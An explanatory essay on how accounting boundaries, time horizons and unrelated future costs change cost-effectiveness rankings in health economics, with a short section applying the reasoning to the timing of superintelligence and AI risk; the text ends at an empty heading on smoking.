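# How time horizon and accounting boundaries change the ranking of AI safety interventions

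## What does it mean to count the effects of gained time?

An economic evaluation compares courses of action by their costs and consequences. Health services use these evaluations to decide which treatments to fund, and governments use them to choose between roads, regulations and research programmes. A few writers have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, asking whether developing very powerful systems more slowly would leave people better or worse off.

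Interventions that save lives or postpone a danger raise a particular difficulty in all these fields, because they create time in which other things happen. A patient lives longer, a dangerous technology arrives later, or the world carries on because a catastrophe was prevented. Gained time is any time that exists, or that people live under different conditions, only because of the intervention. For example, a man who survives a heart attack at 60 may need dementia care at 85, and an analyst who adds the cost of that care to the cost of the heart treatment may prefer a different treatment.

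### Costs, QALYs and thresholds

*An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* (Turner, Archer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main types of evaluation differ in how they express outcomes. Cost-benefit analysis expresses both costs and outcomes in money, so an official can compare a vaccine with a railway. Cost-effectiveness analysis leaves outcomes in a natural unit, such as life-years gained or cases of malaria averted. Health economists usually want a unit that works across diseases, and the common choice is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A QALY count multiplies years of life by a weight for their quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. For example, two years at a weight of 0.75 equal 1.5 QALYs.

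Every full evaluation needs a comparator, which is what would happen without the intervention. The standard result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which divides the extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), both measured relative to the comparator. A decision-maker compares the ICER with a threshold, the highest cost per QALY they will accept.

Under a fixed budget the threshold has a concrete meaning. Suppose a health service produces one QALY for every £20,000 it spends elsewhere. A treatment that costs £24,000 then takes 1.2 QALYs away from other patients, and it has to deliver more than 1.2 to be worth funding. Net benefit expresses the same comparison in pounds:

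net benefit = (QALYs × threshold) − cost

A positive figure means that the treatment does more good than the care it displaces.

### Boundary, horizon and perspective

Before calculating, the analyst has to choose an accounting boundary, which is the rule for which consequences to count. De Vries, van Baal and Brouwer (2018), in *Future Costs in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, sort the costs that arise in added life-years into related medical costs (visits to a cardiologist after a heart attack), unrelated medical costs (a broken leg some years later) and non-medical costs (food and housing, less whatever the survivor produces by working). NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, tells analysts to include the related medical costs and leave out the unrelated ones. Health economists have disputed this rule since the 1990s.

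The time horizon is the length of time over which consequences count. NICE requires a lifetime horizon wherever treatments differ in survival, because an analyst who stops counting after five years may include the cost of an operation but miss the two years it adds at the end of a life. Outside medicine, the conventions are shorter and more varied. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, sets 60 years for infrastructure and 10 for regulations. For proposals with large effects beyond 60 years, such as nuclear waste storage, departments have to agree a period with the Treasury.

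Perspective is the choice of whose costs and benefits count. A health service evaluating a vaccination programme counts the cost of the vaccine and the nurse's time. A societal perspective also includes the patient's bus fare and lost wages. Sittimart, Rattanavipapong and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of the perspectives used in health economic evaluations*, warn that this choice alone can change a study's conclusion, and that there is no single right choice.

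Perspective and boundary overlap but are not the same. NICE's calculation excludes a survivor's rent because the health service does not pay it, but it also excludes the cost of treating a survivor's broken leg, which the health service does pay.

### Two treatments

An invented example shows how much the accounting boundary can matter. Treatment A costs £24,000 and gives a patient two more years of life, worth 1.5 QALYs. Treatment B costs £21,600 and adds no time, but relieves a painful condition, which is worth 1.2 QALYs. A costs £16,000 per QALY and B costs £18,000. Both are below a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, and A looks like the better use of the money.

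A's patient will also need care for unrelated conditions during the two extra years, at £4,000 a year. Including this care raises A's cost to £32,000 and its cost per QALY to £21,333, which is higher than B's and above the threshold. (The example ignores discounting, which gives later costs and benefits less weight.) B's figure doesn't change, because B doesn't extend its patient's life. For this reason, de Vries and colleagues hold that leaving out future costs biases decisions in favour of treatments that prolong life and against those that only improve it.

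A's net benefit falls from £6,000 to minus £2,000, while B's stays at £2,400. A's rank changes because it drops below B, and the sign of its net benefit changes because it now does less good than the care it displaces. These two changes can occur separately, depending on the other numbers. For instance, NICE revised its manual in March 2026 to reflect a new threshold and now asks for results at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. At those values, the same £4,000 a year has milder effects.

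| Value of a QALY | A, unrelated care left out | A, unrelated care counted | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £6,000 | −£2,000 | £2,400 |
| £25,000 | £13,500 | £5,500 | £8,400 |
| £35,000 | £28,500 | £20,500 | £20,400 |

At a £25,000 threshold, A loses first place but is still worth funding if B is not available. At £35,000, A stays first by £100. Net benefit can also change sign without changing the ranking. For example, a Treatment C might also add two years and have a net benefit of £3,000 at the £20,000 threshold. Counting the same £8,000 of care would reduce A's net benefit to minus £2,000 and C's to minus £5,000, so neither would be worth funding, but A would still rank above C.

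Someone who must choose one of two options needs to know how they rank, while someone deciding whether to act at all needs to know whether an option's net value is positive or negative. *The Green Book 2026* has officials use switching values to look for changes in both. A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the preferred option changes, either because another option overtakes it or because its own net value turns negative. In the example, with a threshold of £20,000, B overtakes A once unrelated care costs more than £1,800 per added year, and A stops being worth funding when that cost reaches £3,000.

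### When an order can reverse

The example follows a general rule. Let V be the net benefit of an option as first counted, and O the net value of everything the analyst left out, negative if it is a cost. Suppose A starts ahead. B overtakes A only if

O(B) − O(A) > V(A) − V(B)

The order reverses when the omitted effects favour the lower-ranked option by more than the original gap. For the two treatments, the omitted effects differ by £8,000 and the original gap was £3,600, so the order reverses.

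Omitting an effect does not change how two options rank if the effect is the same for both, however large it is. When the options are close, omitting even a small effect that differs between them can change the ranking. *The Green Book 2026* recommends that analysts focus on the costs and benefits most likely to separate the options, and this is a reason to do so rather than try to list everything that might follow.

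The rule holds for net benefit but not for cost per QALY. If each treatment saved the health service the same sum, and that sum was more than £12,000, B would have the lower cost per QALY even though the gap between them in pounds would be unchanged. For a related reason, Turner and colleagues caution that when only one option can be chosen, the best is not necessarily the one with the lowest cost per unit of effect. When unrelated care costs £1,600 a year, B has the lower cost per QALY but A still has the higher net benefit, so A is the better choice if a patient can have only one of them.

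### Two kinds of gained time in AI

The reasoning carries over to AI once it is clear which time an intervention adds. For example, a pause in building the most capable systems adds time before a potentially dangerous system arrives. If the system would have turned out safe, most of the people who live through the pause would have been alive in those years anyway. For them, a five-year pause changes the conditions of those years, which they spend without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) instead of with it.

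Researchers can use the gained time to make the eventual system safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats this as the main benefit of delay and weighs it against longer exposure to other threats to humanity's survival, especially synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year, and the later arrival of cures and better living conditions. The deaths count against delay only to the extent that advanced AI would have prevented them. Bostrom expects that it could prevent most of them, through medicine that reverses ageing.

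The other kind of gained time is time after an avoided catastrophe. A safety technique that makes a system less likely to kill everyone, without changing its arrival date, adds only this kind. Nobody would have lived those years otherwise, so they more closely resemble a patient's added life-years. People still die of ordinary causes during them, but it would be odd to count those deaths against the technique, since the same people would have died sooner without it. The benefits of a working system matter more, as do any further dangers the survivors face, including later AI systems. A delay can add both kinds of time, because it gives people more years before the system arrives and, if researchers use those years well, a better chance of surviving its arrival.

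Such dangers can be described by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. When the rate is constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate. Bostrom uses this to turn death rates into life expectancies. Forty remaining years correspond to a hazard of 2.5 per cent a year, while the roughly 0.07 per cent that healthy people in their early twenties face would give about 1,400 years if it never rose with age. Similarly, the time a civilisation gains by escaping one catastrophe depends on its risk of later ones. It gains 500 years on average if that risk is a constant 0.2 per cent a year, and 100 years if it is 1 per cent.

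Writers on catastrophic risk separate state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new technology however long the move takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, which calls the second kind "step risk", and takes the name "transition risk" from the philosopher Toby Ord. Delay normally adds state risk in exchange for lower transition risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and that all other threats together add 0.2 per cent a year. Waiting ten years adds about 2 per cent of state risk, so safety research during those years must cut the transition risk to about 8.2 per cent to leave humanity's chances of survival unchanged.

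That sum depends on the assumption that a successful superintelligence would have removed the other threats at once. If those threats would have continued at the same rate with or without superintelligence, they add the same risk to both options, and any reduction in transition risk counts in favour of waiting. McAleese assumes that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, and concludes that delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it when the risk from AI is relatively low.

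### Where the medical comparison is weak

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, but the disease could kill the patient first. The comparison captures the choice between a one-off risk and one that accumulates, but it is weaker in two other respects.

Unlike a patient, who takes the risk, receives the benefit and can refuse, a population is made up of people with different stakes. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, so no single patient's interest determines when it should arrive. A one-in-ten chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten can also produce the same total of expected life-years, but many people would think the difference important, and someone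 might accept one and refuse the other.

The evidence is also weaker for superintelligence than for surgery. Surgeons have survival curves from patients who did and did not have the operation. NICE prefers randomised trials, and when analysts project survival beyond the end of a trial, it asks for several scenarios, including one in which the treatment brings no further benefit after patients stop using it. Where data are missing, it allows structured estimates by experts but warns that these are highly uncertain and at risk of bias. There are no trials of superintelligence from which to project. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes any estimate of the best level of AI risk to accept as "necessarily very speculative". Ordinary mortality is the only part of the calculation that statisticians have measured well, but it would be a mistake to give it extra weight for that reason.

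Switching values are more useful in these conditions than a single best estimate. In the ten-year example, an analyst who accepts the other figures only needs to judge whether ten years of research would cut the transition risk by nearly a fifth, rather than predict exactly how safe the system would become.

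## Should a treatment be charged for the costs of living longer?

Two papers in the same 1997 issue of the *Journal of Health Economics* disagreed about how to treat the costs of a survivor's later life. Garber and Phelps (1997), in *Economic foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis*, found that analysts could leave out unrelated costs if they did so consistently. Meltzer (1997), in *Accounting for future costs in medical cost-effectiveness analysis*, found that analysts had to count all future costs. Both sides accept that related medical costs should be counted, but they disagree about unrelated medical care and non-medical costs (consumption minus production).

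### When leaving the costs out does no harm

Garber and Phelps (2008), in *Future costs and the future of cost-effectiveness analysis*, call later spending unrelated if the best amount to spend on a surviving patient does not depend on earlier treatment. The treatment affects whether the patient survives to need care, but not how much they need. Garber and Phelps say an analyst can either count unrelated costs or leave them out and use a lower cost-effectiveness threshold.

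Some arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose a treatment costs C and adds L years of life, worth Q QALYs, and unrelated care costs c for each added year. The cost per QALY is C/Q without the unrelated care. With it, the figure is

(C + cL)/Q = C/Q + c × (L/Q)

If the last term is the same for every treatment, counting unrelated care raises every ICER by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, and the threshold only has to rise by that amount. But the term is the same only if a year of unrelated care costs the same for every patient and every treatment adds the same number of years per QALY.

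In their 1997 model, Garber and Phelps meet the first condition by assuming that earnings, medical spending and other consumption do not vary with age. They also assume that people consume exactly what they produce at every age, so an added year of life has no net cost to others. De Vries and colleagues find these assumptions hard to justify. People need more medical care as they get older, and they produce more than they consume only in the middle of life. In Denmark, for example, production exceeds consumption between the ages of 24 and 62. Saving a 40-year-old therefore adds to the resources available to other people for some years, while saving an 80-year-old usually reduces them.

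The second condition fails whenever a treatment improves life without extending it, as Treatment B does in the previous section's example. L is zero for B, so including the costs of living longer leaves its ICER unchanged but raises Treatment A's by £5,333. No single change to the threshold can correct for both.

Meltzer dropped the assumption that spending and earnings are the same at every age. He found that cost-effectiveness analysis is consistent with maximising a person's lifetime wellbeing only if it includes all future medical and non-medical spending. His estimates suggested that including these costs could substantially change how treatments compare, particularly when a treatment extends life more than it improves its quality. He concluded that in older populations the usual methods overvalued life-extending treatments relative to those that improve quality of life.

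### Survival in the budget

Lee (2008), in *Future costs in cost effectiveness analysis*, sided with Garber and Phelps and went further, arguing that counting unrelated costs distorts decisions. He reproduced Meltzer's result and traced it to the model's budget constraint, which limits what people can spend over their lives. Meltzer had modelled this constraint as an annuity, a contract that pays its holder an income for life, and Lee thought this was problematic.

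Suppose 1,000 people pool their savings, and each member who reaches 81 receives £10,000 for that year's living costs. If half of them reach 81, they need £5 million. If a treatment raises the proportion to 60 per cent, they need £6 million and have £1 million less to spend on other things. Now suppose instead that each person has to set aside £10,000 for that year, whether or not they live to see it. They set aside £10 million with or without the treatment, so living longer appears to cost nothing.

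Lee's constraint resembles the second arrangement because it leaves out the probability of survival. Feenstra, van Baal and colleagues (2008), in *Future costs in economic evaluations*, called it unrealistic and uncommon. Once the constraint includes survival, living longer leads to extra spending, which belongs in the calculation. Feenstra and colleagues also argued that Lee's own model, applied to how analysts actually work, implies that unrelated medical costs should count. According to de Vries and colleagues, Lee's model never meaningfully included these costs because it left out survival. If so, it could hardly show that they were irrelevant.

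The reply is convincing for a public health service, however household savings are best modelled. A health service resembles the pool because it pays for more hip replacements when more people are alive.

### The fixed-budget argument

These models dealt with the welfare of individuals or of society. NICE has a narrower aim, which is to get as much health as possible from a fixed budget. Van Baal, Meltzer and Brouwer (2016), in *Future costs, fixed health care budgets, and the decision rules of cost-effectiveness analysis*, showed that the cost of treating a survivor's later illnesses still matters under that aim. Their model has two periods and a decision-maker who wants to maximise QALYs. A life-saving treatment in the first period leaves more people to care for in the second, and the budget does not grow to match.

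For example, a health service with £4 million to spend next year on 1,000 patients has £4,000 for each. If a life-saving programme raises the number of patients to 1,100, the service has about £3,636 for each. Other patients lose care as a result, whether the survivors go on to develop heart disease or dementia. Van Baal, Meltzer and Brouwer conclude that evaluations have to count both related and unrelated medical costs.

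Counting the cost of unrelated care makes treatments look more expensive, but it leads to better health because it changes which treatments are chosen. Treatment A produces 1.5 QALYs and costs £32,000 when unrelated care is included. At £20,000 per QALY, the same money would produce 1.6 QALYs elsewhere.

That comparison is fair only if the £20,000 also includes unrelated care. Some of the care that A displaces would have extended lives too, and cutting it saves the service the later costs of those lives. Morton, Adler and colleagues (2016) therefore hold in *Unrelated Future Costs and Unrelated Future Benefits* that an analyst who counts unrelated care for a new treatment should also count it in the threshold. If the displaced care costs £22,000 per QALY with unrelated care included, A is worth funding after all. Garber and Phelps were right that the threshold has to change when what the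 ratio includes changes. But the new threshold is the same for every treatment, so it can't make up for costs that differ between treatments.

### What a QALY estimate already contains

A separate argument for counting unrelated care depends on how analysts estimate QALYs. Nyman (2004), in *Should the consumption of survivors be included as a cost*, proposed that analysts match costs to benefits. They should include a cost if it directly produces the benefits they are measuring, and leave it out if it produces benefits they are not measuring, even when the treatment caused the cost. They should also include any cost that the treatment causes and that brings no offsetting benefit.

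To estimate how long a heart patient will live, an analyst often uses a life table, which records deaths from all causes. Many of the people in the table would have died sooner without antibiotics, insulin or cancer surgery. The quality weights also come from people who had been treated for other conditions, such as broken legs and depression. The QALYs credited to a heart operation therefore include health that other treatments produced. Under Nyman's rule, an analyst who counts that health should also count the cost of those treatments.

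Morton and colleagues set out the four possible ways to handle the costs and benefits of unrelated care. Suppose that 0.6 of Treatment A's 1.5 QALYs depend on the £8,000 of unrelated care. A's cost per QALY under each approach is as follows.

| | Benefits of unrelated care counted | Benefits of unrelated care left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs counted** | £21,333 | £35,556 |
| **Costs left out** | £16,000 | £26,667 |

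NICE's rule generally gives the lowest figure, £16,000, because it leaves out the costs but keeps the benefits. Morton and colleagues see no reason why this is more acceptable than the opposite mistake, which gives £35,556.

An analyst could restore consistency by leaving out both the costs and the benefits of unrelated care, but that would not help life-extending treatments. In the example, it gives £26,667 per QALY, compared with £21,333 from counting both. De Vries and colleagues report that this is generally the case. Unrelated care is a mixture of everything a health service provides, and on average it produces a QALY for less than the threshold (£13,333 in the example), so removing it leaves the treatment with only the more expensive QALYs. Unrelated care that is itself cost-effective cannot push a cost-effective treatment above the £20,000 threshold, provided the analyst counts its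 benefits as well as its costs, because combining two ratios below £20,000 always gives a figure below £20,000.

Another advantage of counting both is that the analysis describes what will happen if the service adopts the treatment, which economists in this debate call external consistency. In *Unrelated medical costs in life-years gained*, Rappange, van Baal and colleagues (2008) compared the different practices for a programme to help smokers quit. They found that counting all the costs and effects of unrelated care was the only practice that was both internally and externally consistent.

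Kearns (2020), in *The relevance of future, unrelated health costs in economic evaluation*, a report for NICE, doubts that appraisals consistently include these benefits. He cites one review in which only six of 71 submissions to NICE from 2005 to 2008 adjusted quality weights for age, and another in which only 24 of 214 British assessments used any data from outside the clinical trial. This evidence is old, and it weakens Nyman's argument less than it might seem. Patients in a trial also see doctors about their other illnesses, so their survival already reflects unrelated care. And an analyst who gives a patient the same quality weight at 85 as at 65 will probably credit the treatment with too many QALYs.

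### The case for leaving unrelated care out

The main argument against counting these costs is that a health service doesn't commit to later care when it funds a treatment today. It can pay for a heart operation now and decide about dementia care when the patient needs it, perhaps differently than it would today. Under Treasury guidance, officials should count the costs that their decision can affect, and on this view the cost of dementia care depends on another decision. Morton and colleagues, who favour inclusion, concede that later care is very uncertain. Nobody knows what it will cost in 2065 to prevent or treat dementia in a woman whom doctors saved at age 30 in 2015.

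However, the same reasoning would exclude a heart patient's later visits to the cardiologist. De Vries and colleagues point out that the service has made no firm commitment to those visits either, yet analysts routinely count them. Morton and colleagues add that refusing the later care may be politically or ethically impossible. For example, a hospital is unlikely to turn away a woman of 50 because a childhood vaccine had kept her alive.

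An analyst who took the commitment argument seriously would also have to estimate how long patients would live without any unrelated care. The nearest evidence comes from countries where few people have access to a doctor. Morton and colleagues note that these countries have poor data and also face infectious disease, bad sanitation and conflict, so the figures are a poor guide to survival without care in a richer country. Uncertainty about 2065 is a good reason to try several assumptions about later care, but it doesn't justify assuming that the care will cost nothing while its benefits continue.

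Opponents of counting the costs of living longer also argue that each treatment should be judged on its own merits. Their standard example is a drug for patients on dialysis. Dialysis often fails the usual cost-effectiveness tests because it is so expensive, but health services pay for it because patients with kidney failure die without it. A drug that extends these patients' lives also extends their time on dialysis. If the analyst counts the cost of the extra dialysis, the drug can fail the test even if it is free.

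In *Should cost effectiveness analyses for NICE always consider future unrelated medical costs?* (2017), van Baal, Morton and colleagues debate this problem with the health economist Sarah Davis. Davis accepts that all future medical costs should count if the only aim is to maximise health, but she argues that health services also have a duty to distribute care fairly and to look after people they cannot cure. Nobody would refuse flu vaccinations to disabled people on the grounds that their early deaths would free money for other patients. She thinks it would be similarly unfair to fund dialysis and then refuse other life-extending treatments to the people who depend on it.

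Dialysis also fits the theory poorly. Garber and Phelps observe that their own model, Meltzer's and Lee's all assume that people choose later medical spending optimally. A health service that pays for dialysis despite its poor value violates that assumption, and counting unrelated care can then make a worthwhile drug look like poor value. But leaving out both the costs and the benefits of dialysis would not make the drug look better, because without dialysis its patients would have almost no life left to extend. The drug looks worthwhile only if the analyst credits it with the years that dialysis makes possible and leaves out the cost of the dialysis.

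*Future unrelated medical costs need to be considered in cost effectiveness analysis* (van Baal, Morton and colleagues, 2018) compares the health service to a poor family that is already paying for a relative's dialysis when she develops terminal cancer. The family could afford a loan for chemotherapy if that were their only expense, but paying for both treatments would ruin them. A good adviser would not tell them to ignore the cost of dialysis just because it is unrelated to the cancer. The comparison is imperfect, since a family chooses for its own members and a health service chooses between strangers. But it does show that unrelated care takes real money, and in a health service, other patients go without as a result.

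Van Baal and colleagues share Davis's discomfort about denying treatment to dialysis patients, but they want decision-makers to deal with it openly. De Vries and colleagues suggest that decision-makers could do this by accepting a higher threshold for particular groups. This seems better than the current rule of leaving the costs out, which favours every treatment that extends life. A higher threshold applies only to the patients it is meant for, and critics can see it and argue about it.

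These costs are also hard to estimate, which is a practical objection to including them. Kearns points out that people with one disease often have others. In the United Kingdom, for example, stroke is three to five times more common among people with cancer than in the general population. An analyst who uses average medical spending will miss part of the cost of keeping cancer patients alive. The averages can also be too high, because much medical spending falls in the last year of life, and a treatment that extends life delays that year without adding another.

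Analysts can handle most of this without predicting every illness. They can combine average spending by age and sex with patients' chances of survival, and adjust separately for the costs of dying. They already treat deaths from other causes in a similar way. A rough estimate is still better than counting these costs as zero. Leaving out unrelated care is not simple either, because someone has to decide which care is unrelated. Garber and Phelps mention that people treated for cancer when young have a higher risk of a second cancer later, and Morton and colleagues quote a reviewer who doubted that anyone knew enough about rheumatoid arthritis to say which diseases were entirely unconnected to it.

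Deciding where to stop counting is harder. If a treatment saves a young woman, the health service may later pay for the birth of her children. An analyst who counts that cost might then have to count the children's medical care, and eventually their children's. Kearns takes this objection from the economist Culyer, who called it a problem of "infinite regress", and concludes that any limit would have to be pragmatic. Nyman's rule does offer a principled limit, because an analyst who does not count the children's QALYs has no reason to count the medical care that produces them.

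Economists disagree about whether to include future medical costs. Kearns describes a 2018 exercise in which 26 experts from 17 countries considered the question in two rounds, with 53 per cent in favour of including them in the first round and 50 per cent in the second. Many of the papers in favour also share authors, so they are not independent. But the objections are mostly about fairness and practicality, and they do not show that counting the benefits of unrelated care but not its costs produces more health.

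### Food, rent and wages

The argument is less settled for non-medical costs, which matter only from a societal perspective. Meltzer's result requires analysts to count a survivor's food and rent as costs and their production as a gain. Nyman's rule would leave both out of existing analyses if QALYs, which measure health, do not capture the enjoyment people get from things like a holiday or a comfortable home. Liljas (2011), in *Welfare, QALYs, and costs*, regards it as well established that these costs belong in the calculation only if their benefits do. Whether QALYs include those benefits is still an open question.

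The answer depends on what people consider when they value health states. Researchers commonly ask them how many years of life they would give up to be healthy, or what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The usual questionnaires do not mention consumption, and nobody has established what standard of living respondents imagine. According to de Vries and colleagues, some respondents think about lost income and leisure without prompting, but the effect on average valuations is usually small. In one experiment, instructions to consider consumption and leisure made no difference, but among people who received no instructions, those who considered them anyway gave significantly lower values. There are few such studies, but they suggest that QALYs do not systematically capture the benefits of consumption and leisure.

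Some consumption would belong in the calculation even if QALYs measured only health. Survivors need food and heating to stay alive, and these produce health just as medicine does, so by Nyman's own reasoning analysts should count them. It is hard to say which goods count as necessities, and de Vries and colleagues note that clean water, safer food and safer roads have all contributed to longer lives.

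Nyman (2011), in *Measurement of QALYS and the welfare implications of survivor consumption*, gives another reason to leave consumption out. When someone else pays for medical care with uncertain results, it is unclear whether the care is worth its cost. But people buy their own food and holidays, presumably only when they expect to gain more than they spend. Nyman infers that the net effect of this consumption is positive and that analysts can safely ignore it. However, a positive effect can still change a ranking if it is larger for one treatment than for another. The inference also assumes that people spend their own money. A pensioner may live partly on younger people's contributions, and the pensioner's willingness to spend that money does not show that the contributors gain.

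Lee and Meltzer disagreed about pensions for a related reason. Lee wanted to count pensions and income from savings as well as earnings, because leaving them out could make the calculation badly wrong for the elderly. Meltzer replied that a pension transfers resources between people without creating any, so it makes no difference from a societal perspective. From that perspective Meltzer is right, because a retired person's food uses up resources whoever pays for it.

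Many countries that take a societal perspective count what survivors produce but not their non-medical consumption. This is hard to defend on any of these theories, since most of the arguments apply equally to production and consumption. *Distributional consequences of including survivor costs in economic evaluations* points out that the practice also benefits higher socio-economic groups, who produce the most but consume the most too.

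The threshold might also include the benefits of consumption. Some thresholds come from surveys of how much people would pay for an extra QALY. Respondents may well think of what they would do with an extra year, including the meals and holidays, and the threshold would then include benefits that the QALY leaves out. De Vries and colleagues found in 2018 that nobody in the debate had considered this possibility, and *The impact of different perspectives on the cost-effectiveness of remote patient monitoring* still describes it as unclear how far thresholds reflect such benefits. For now, de Vries and colleagues advise analysts to report non-medical costs separately from the main result, so that decision-makers can see them without having to take a side.

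## How often does counting those costs change the decision?

Counting the cost of unrelated care changes a funding decision only if a life-extending treatment was already close to the threshold. If the extra care adds £8,000 per QALY and the threshold is £25,000, a treatment at £10,000 per QALY still passes and one at £30,000 fails either way. Only treatments between £17,000 and £25,000 switch from good value to poor value. How often the decision changes therefore depends on how much the extra care costs and how many treatments are in that range.

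### Treatments near the threshold

Van Baal and colleagues give an English example in which counting these costs does change the decision. Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI) replaces a narrowed heart valve through a thin tube, without open surgery. The patients in their example are over 75, are too ill for an ordinary operation and usually have several other diseases. An evaluation that followed NICE's rules found that TAVI gave each patient 1.56 QALYs at £16,100 per QALY. It counted repeat operations but not unrelated care in the added years, such as dementia care. Counting all unrelated care raises the figure to £23,500, above van Baal and colleagues' threshold of £20,000.

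Van Baal and colleagues also estimate how much health would be lost by wrongly funding TAVI. TAVI costs about £37,000 per patient when unrelated care is included. At £20,000 per QALY, the same money would produce 1.85 QALYs elsewhere, which is 0.29 more than TAVI produces. Across the roughly 2,000 eligible patients in England, the loss is 580 QALYs. They report "almost 700", which is too high on their own figures, but TAVI still does less good than the care it displaces.

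At £25,000 per QALY, the lower of the two values that NICE adopted in March 2026, TAVI passes whether or not unrelated care counts, but the margin is small. In *Cured Today, Ill Tomorrow*, Perry-Duxbury, Asaria and colleagues (2020) recalculated TAVI's cost per QALY in 2018 prices and got £23,507. An increase of little more than 6 per cent would take it above £25,000, and prices in Britain have risen by much more than that since 2018. The price of the valve may not have followed the general rise, so only a new evaluation could show whether unrelated care still changes the result.

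NICE's committees also have some discretion, so a higher ICER makes approval less likely without ruling it out. Below £25,000 per QALY, NICE normally expects them to decide on cost-effectiveness alone. Above it, they also consider how certain the estimate is, whether the QALY misses any benefits and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, they need an increasingly strong case. Van Baal and colleagues cite research in which each extra £1,000 per QALY lowered the odds of a NICE recommendation by about 7 per cent. If that effect compounds, the extra £7,400 for TAVI, which NICE recommended in 2017, would lower the odds by about 40 per cent. A treatment with an 80 per cent chance of approval would then have a 70 per cent chance.

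In other cases the costs are large but the decision stays the same. Dutch analysts calculated the cost-effectiveness of sacubitril/valsartan, a drug for chronic heart failure, with and without the costs of unrelated care, because the national rules changed while the authorities were assessing it. De Vries and colleagues report that the drug adds 0.39 years of life and 0.33 QALYs, and costs €5,839 more than the older treatment. Unrelated care adds €2,950, which raises the ICER by half, from €17,600 to €26,491. The Dutch threshold ranges from €20,000 to €80,000 depending on the severity of the disease. Both ICERs are well below the €50,000 threshold that applied to this drug. For a condition with a €20,000 threshold, counting unrelated care would have changed the decision.

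Pomalidomide, a drug for multiple myeloma (a blood cancer), has the largest increase in cost per QALY of these examples. A Swedish evaluation put its cost at €56,682 per QALY. Counting what survivors would produce lowered this by only €457, because most of them would be retired. Counting what they would consume then raised it to €84,867. Sweden agreed to pay for the drug anyway. De Vries and colleagues estimate that about €25,900 of the increase was for non-medical consumption such as food and housing, and only about €2,700 was for medical care. Counting only the medical care would have raised the cost per QALY by about 5 per cent.

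Perry-Duxbury and colleagues also examined two cancer drugs that NICE had recommended. Including unrelated care raised the ICER of osimertinib, for lung cancer, from £42,956 to £47,225, and that of midostaurin, for acute myeloid leukaemia, from £38,033 to £40,594. Both ICERs were already above £35,000, so neither crossed a threshold. The paper's abstract reports increases of 7 to 13 per cent, but this range excludes TAVI, whose ICER rose by 39 per cent. TAVI patients were 80 when treatment began, compared with 62 for osimertinib and 48 for midostaurin, and many also had diabetes, which is expensive to treat.

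Of these five treatments, only TAVI crosses its threshold. Researchers chose several of the cases to illustrate the effect, so the five can't be used to estimate how often decisions change. That would require recalculating a complete series of past appraisals, which none of these studies does.

### How much the extra years cost

Perry-Duxbury and colleagues separated the cost of living longer from the cost of treatment by imagining a life saved at no cost, for example by preventing a car accident. The only cost is then the person's later medical care, which comes to about £1,300 per QALY for a newborn and £8,000 for someone aged 80. At a £25,000 threshold, counting this cost would change the result for newborns only if a treatment already cost more than £23,700 per QALY. The researchers think this should ease the worry that counting later medical care would weigh heavily against treatments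 for children.

These estimates are probably too low for older people. They use spending data from 2011 and leave out long-term care, such as nursing homes, which older people use most.

*Future medical and non-medical costs and their impact on the cost-effectiveness* (Mokri, Kvamme and colleagues, 2022) makes the same kind of estimate for five countries. The table shows how many euros per QALY these future costs add to the cost of preventing a death, in 2020 prices and with costs and health discounted at 3.5 per cent a year.

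| Cost added per QALY | Netherlands | Germany | United Kingdom | Spain | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care, death prevented at 25 | €5,200 | €3,600 | €3,200 | €2,300 | €500 |
| Medical care, at 50 | €8,800 | €6,700 | €5,500 | €3,200 | €600 |
| Medical care, at 65 | €14,200 | €10,400 | €8,100 | €4,000 | €800 |
| Medical care, at 75 | €22,200 | €14,500 | €10,100 | €4,900 | €1,000 |
| Non-medical consumption, at 25 | €10,900 | €13,700 | €14,000 | €11,600 | €8,400 |
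| Non-medical consumption, at 75 | €12,600 | €17,800 | €15,200 | €15,700 | €9,600 |

Estimated medical costs at age 75 are 22 times higher in the Netherlands than in Greece, but much of that gap comes from differences in what the data cover. The Greek figures cover only hospital inpatients, while the Dutch ones include general practice, medicines and long-term care. Greek and Spanish patients also pay for more of their care themselves, and the estimates leave out most of that spending. Costs rise with age in all five countries, so that pattern is more reliable than the differences between them.

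Non-medical consumption changes much less with age than medical spending does, and in most of the table it is larger. Counting food and rent can therefore matter more than counting unrelated medical care. Mokri and colleagues added both to an evaluation of sacubitril/valsartan for Dutch patients aged 65, and its ICER rose from €19,200 to about €43,000. Assuming the drug worked equally well everywhere, the same costs would add €29,800 per QALY in Germany, €20,100 in Spain and €11,600 in Greece. The Spanish figure, which excludes the price of the drug, is two-thirds of the usual €30,000 threshold there.

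### When survivors pay their way

Counting future costs can also make a treatment look cheaper. Meltzer and colleagues studied intensive therapy for young adults with type 1 diabetes, which keeps blood sugar closer to normal than standard treatment does. When they added the cost of unrelated illnesses and non-medical consumption, and subtracted earnings, the cost per QALY fell from $22,576 to $9,626.

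The therapy added about as many years of life before age 65 as after it. The years before 65 brought net savings from patients' work, and the later years brought costs. The savings came decades sooner, so discounting gave them more weight.

This result depends on counting earnings. From the health service's perspective, the same patients only add medical costs, so the therapy would look more expensive. An analyst can't assume that the ICER will keep rising as the boundary widens.

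### Smoking and the time horizon

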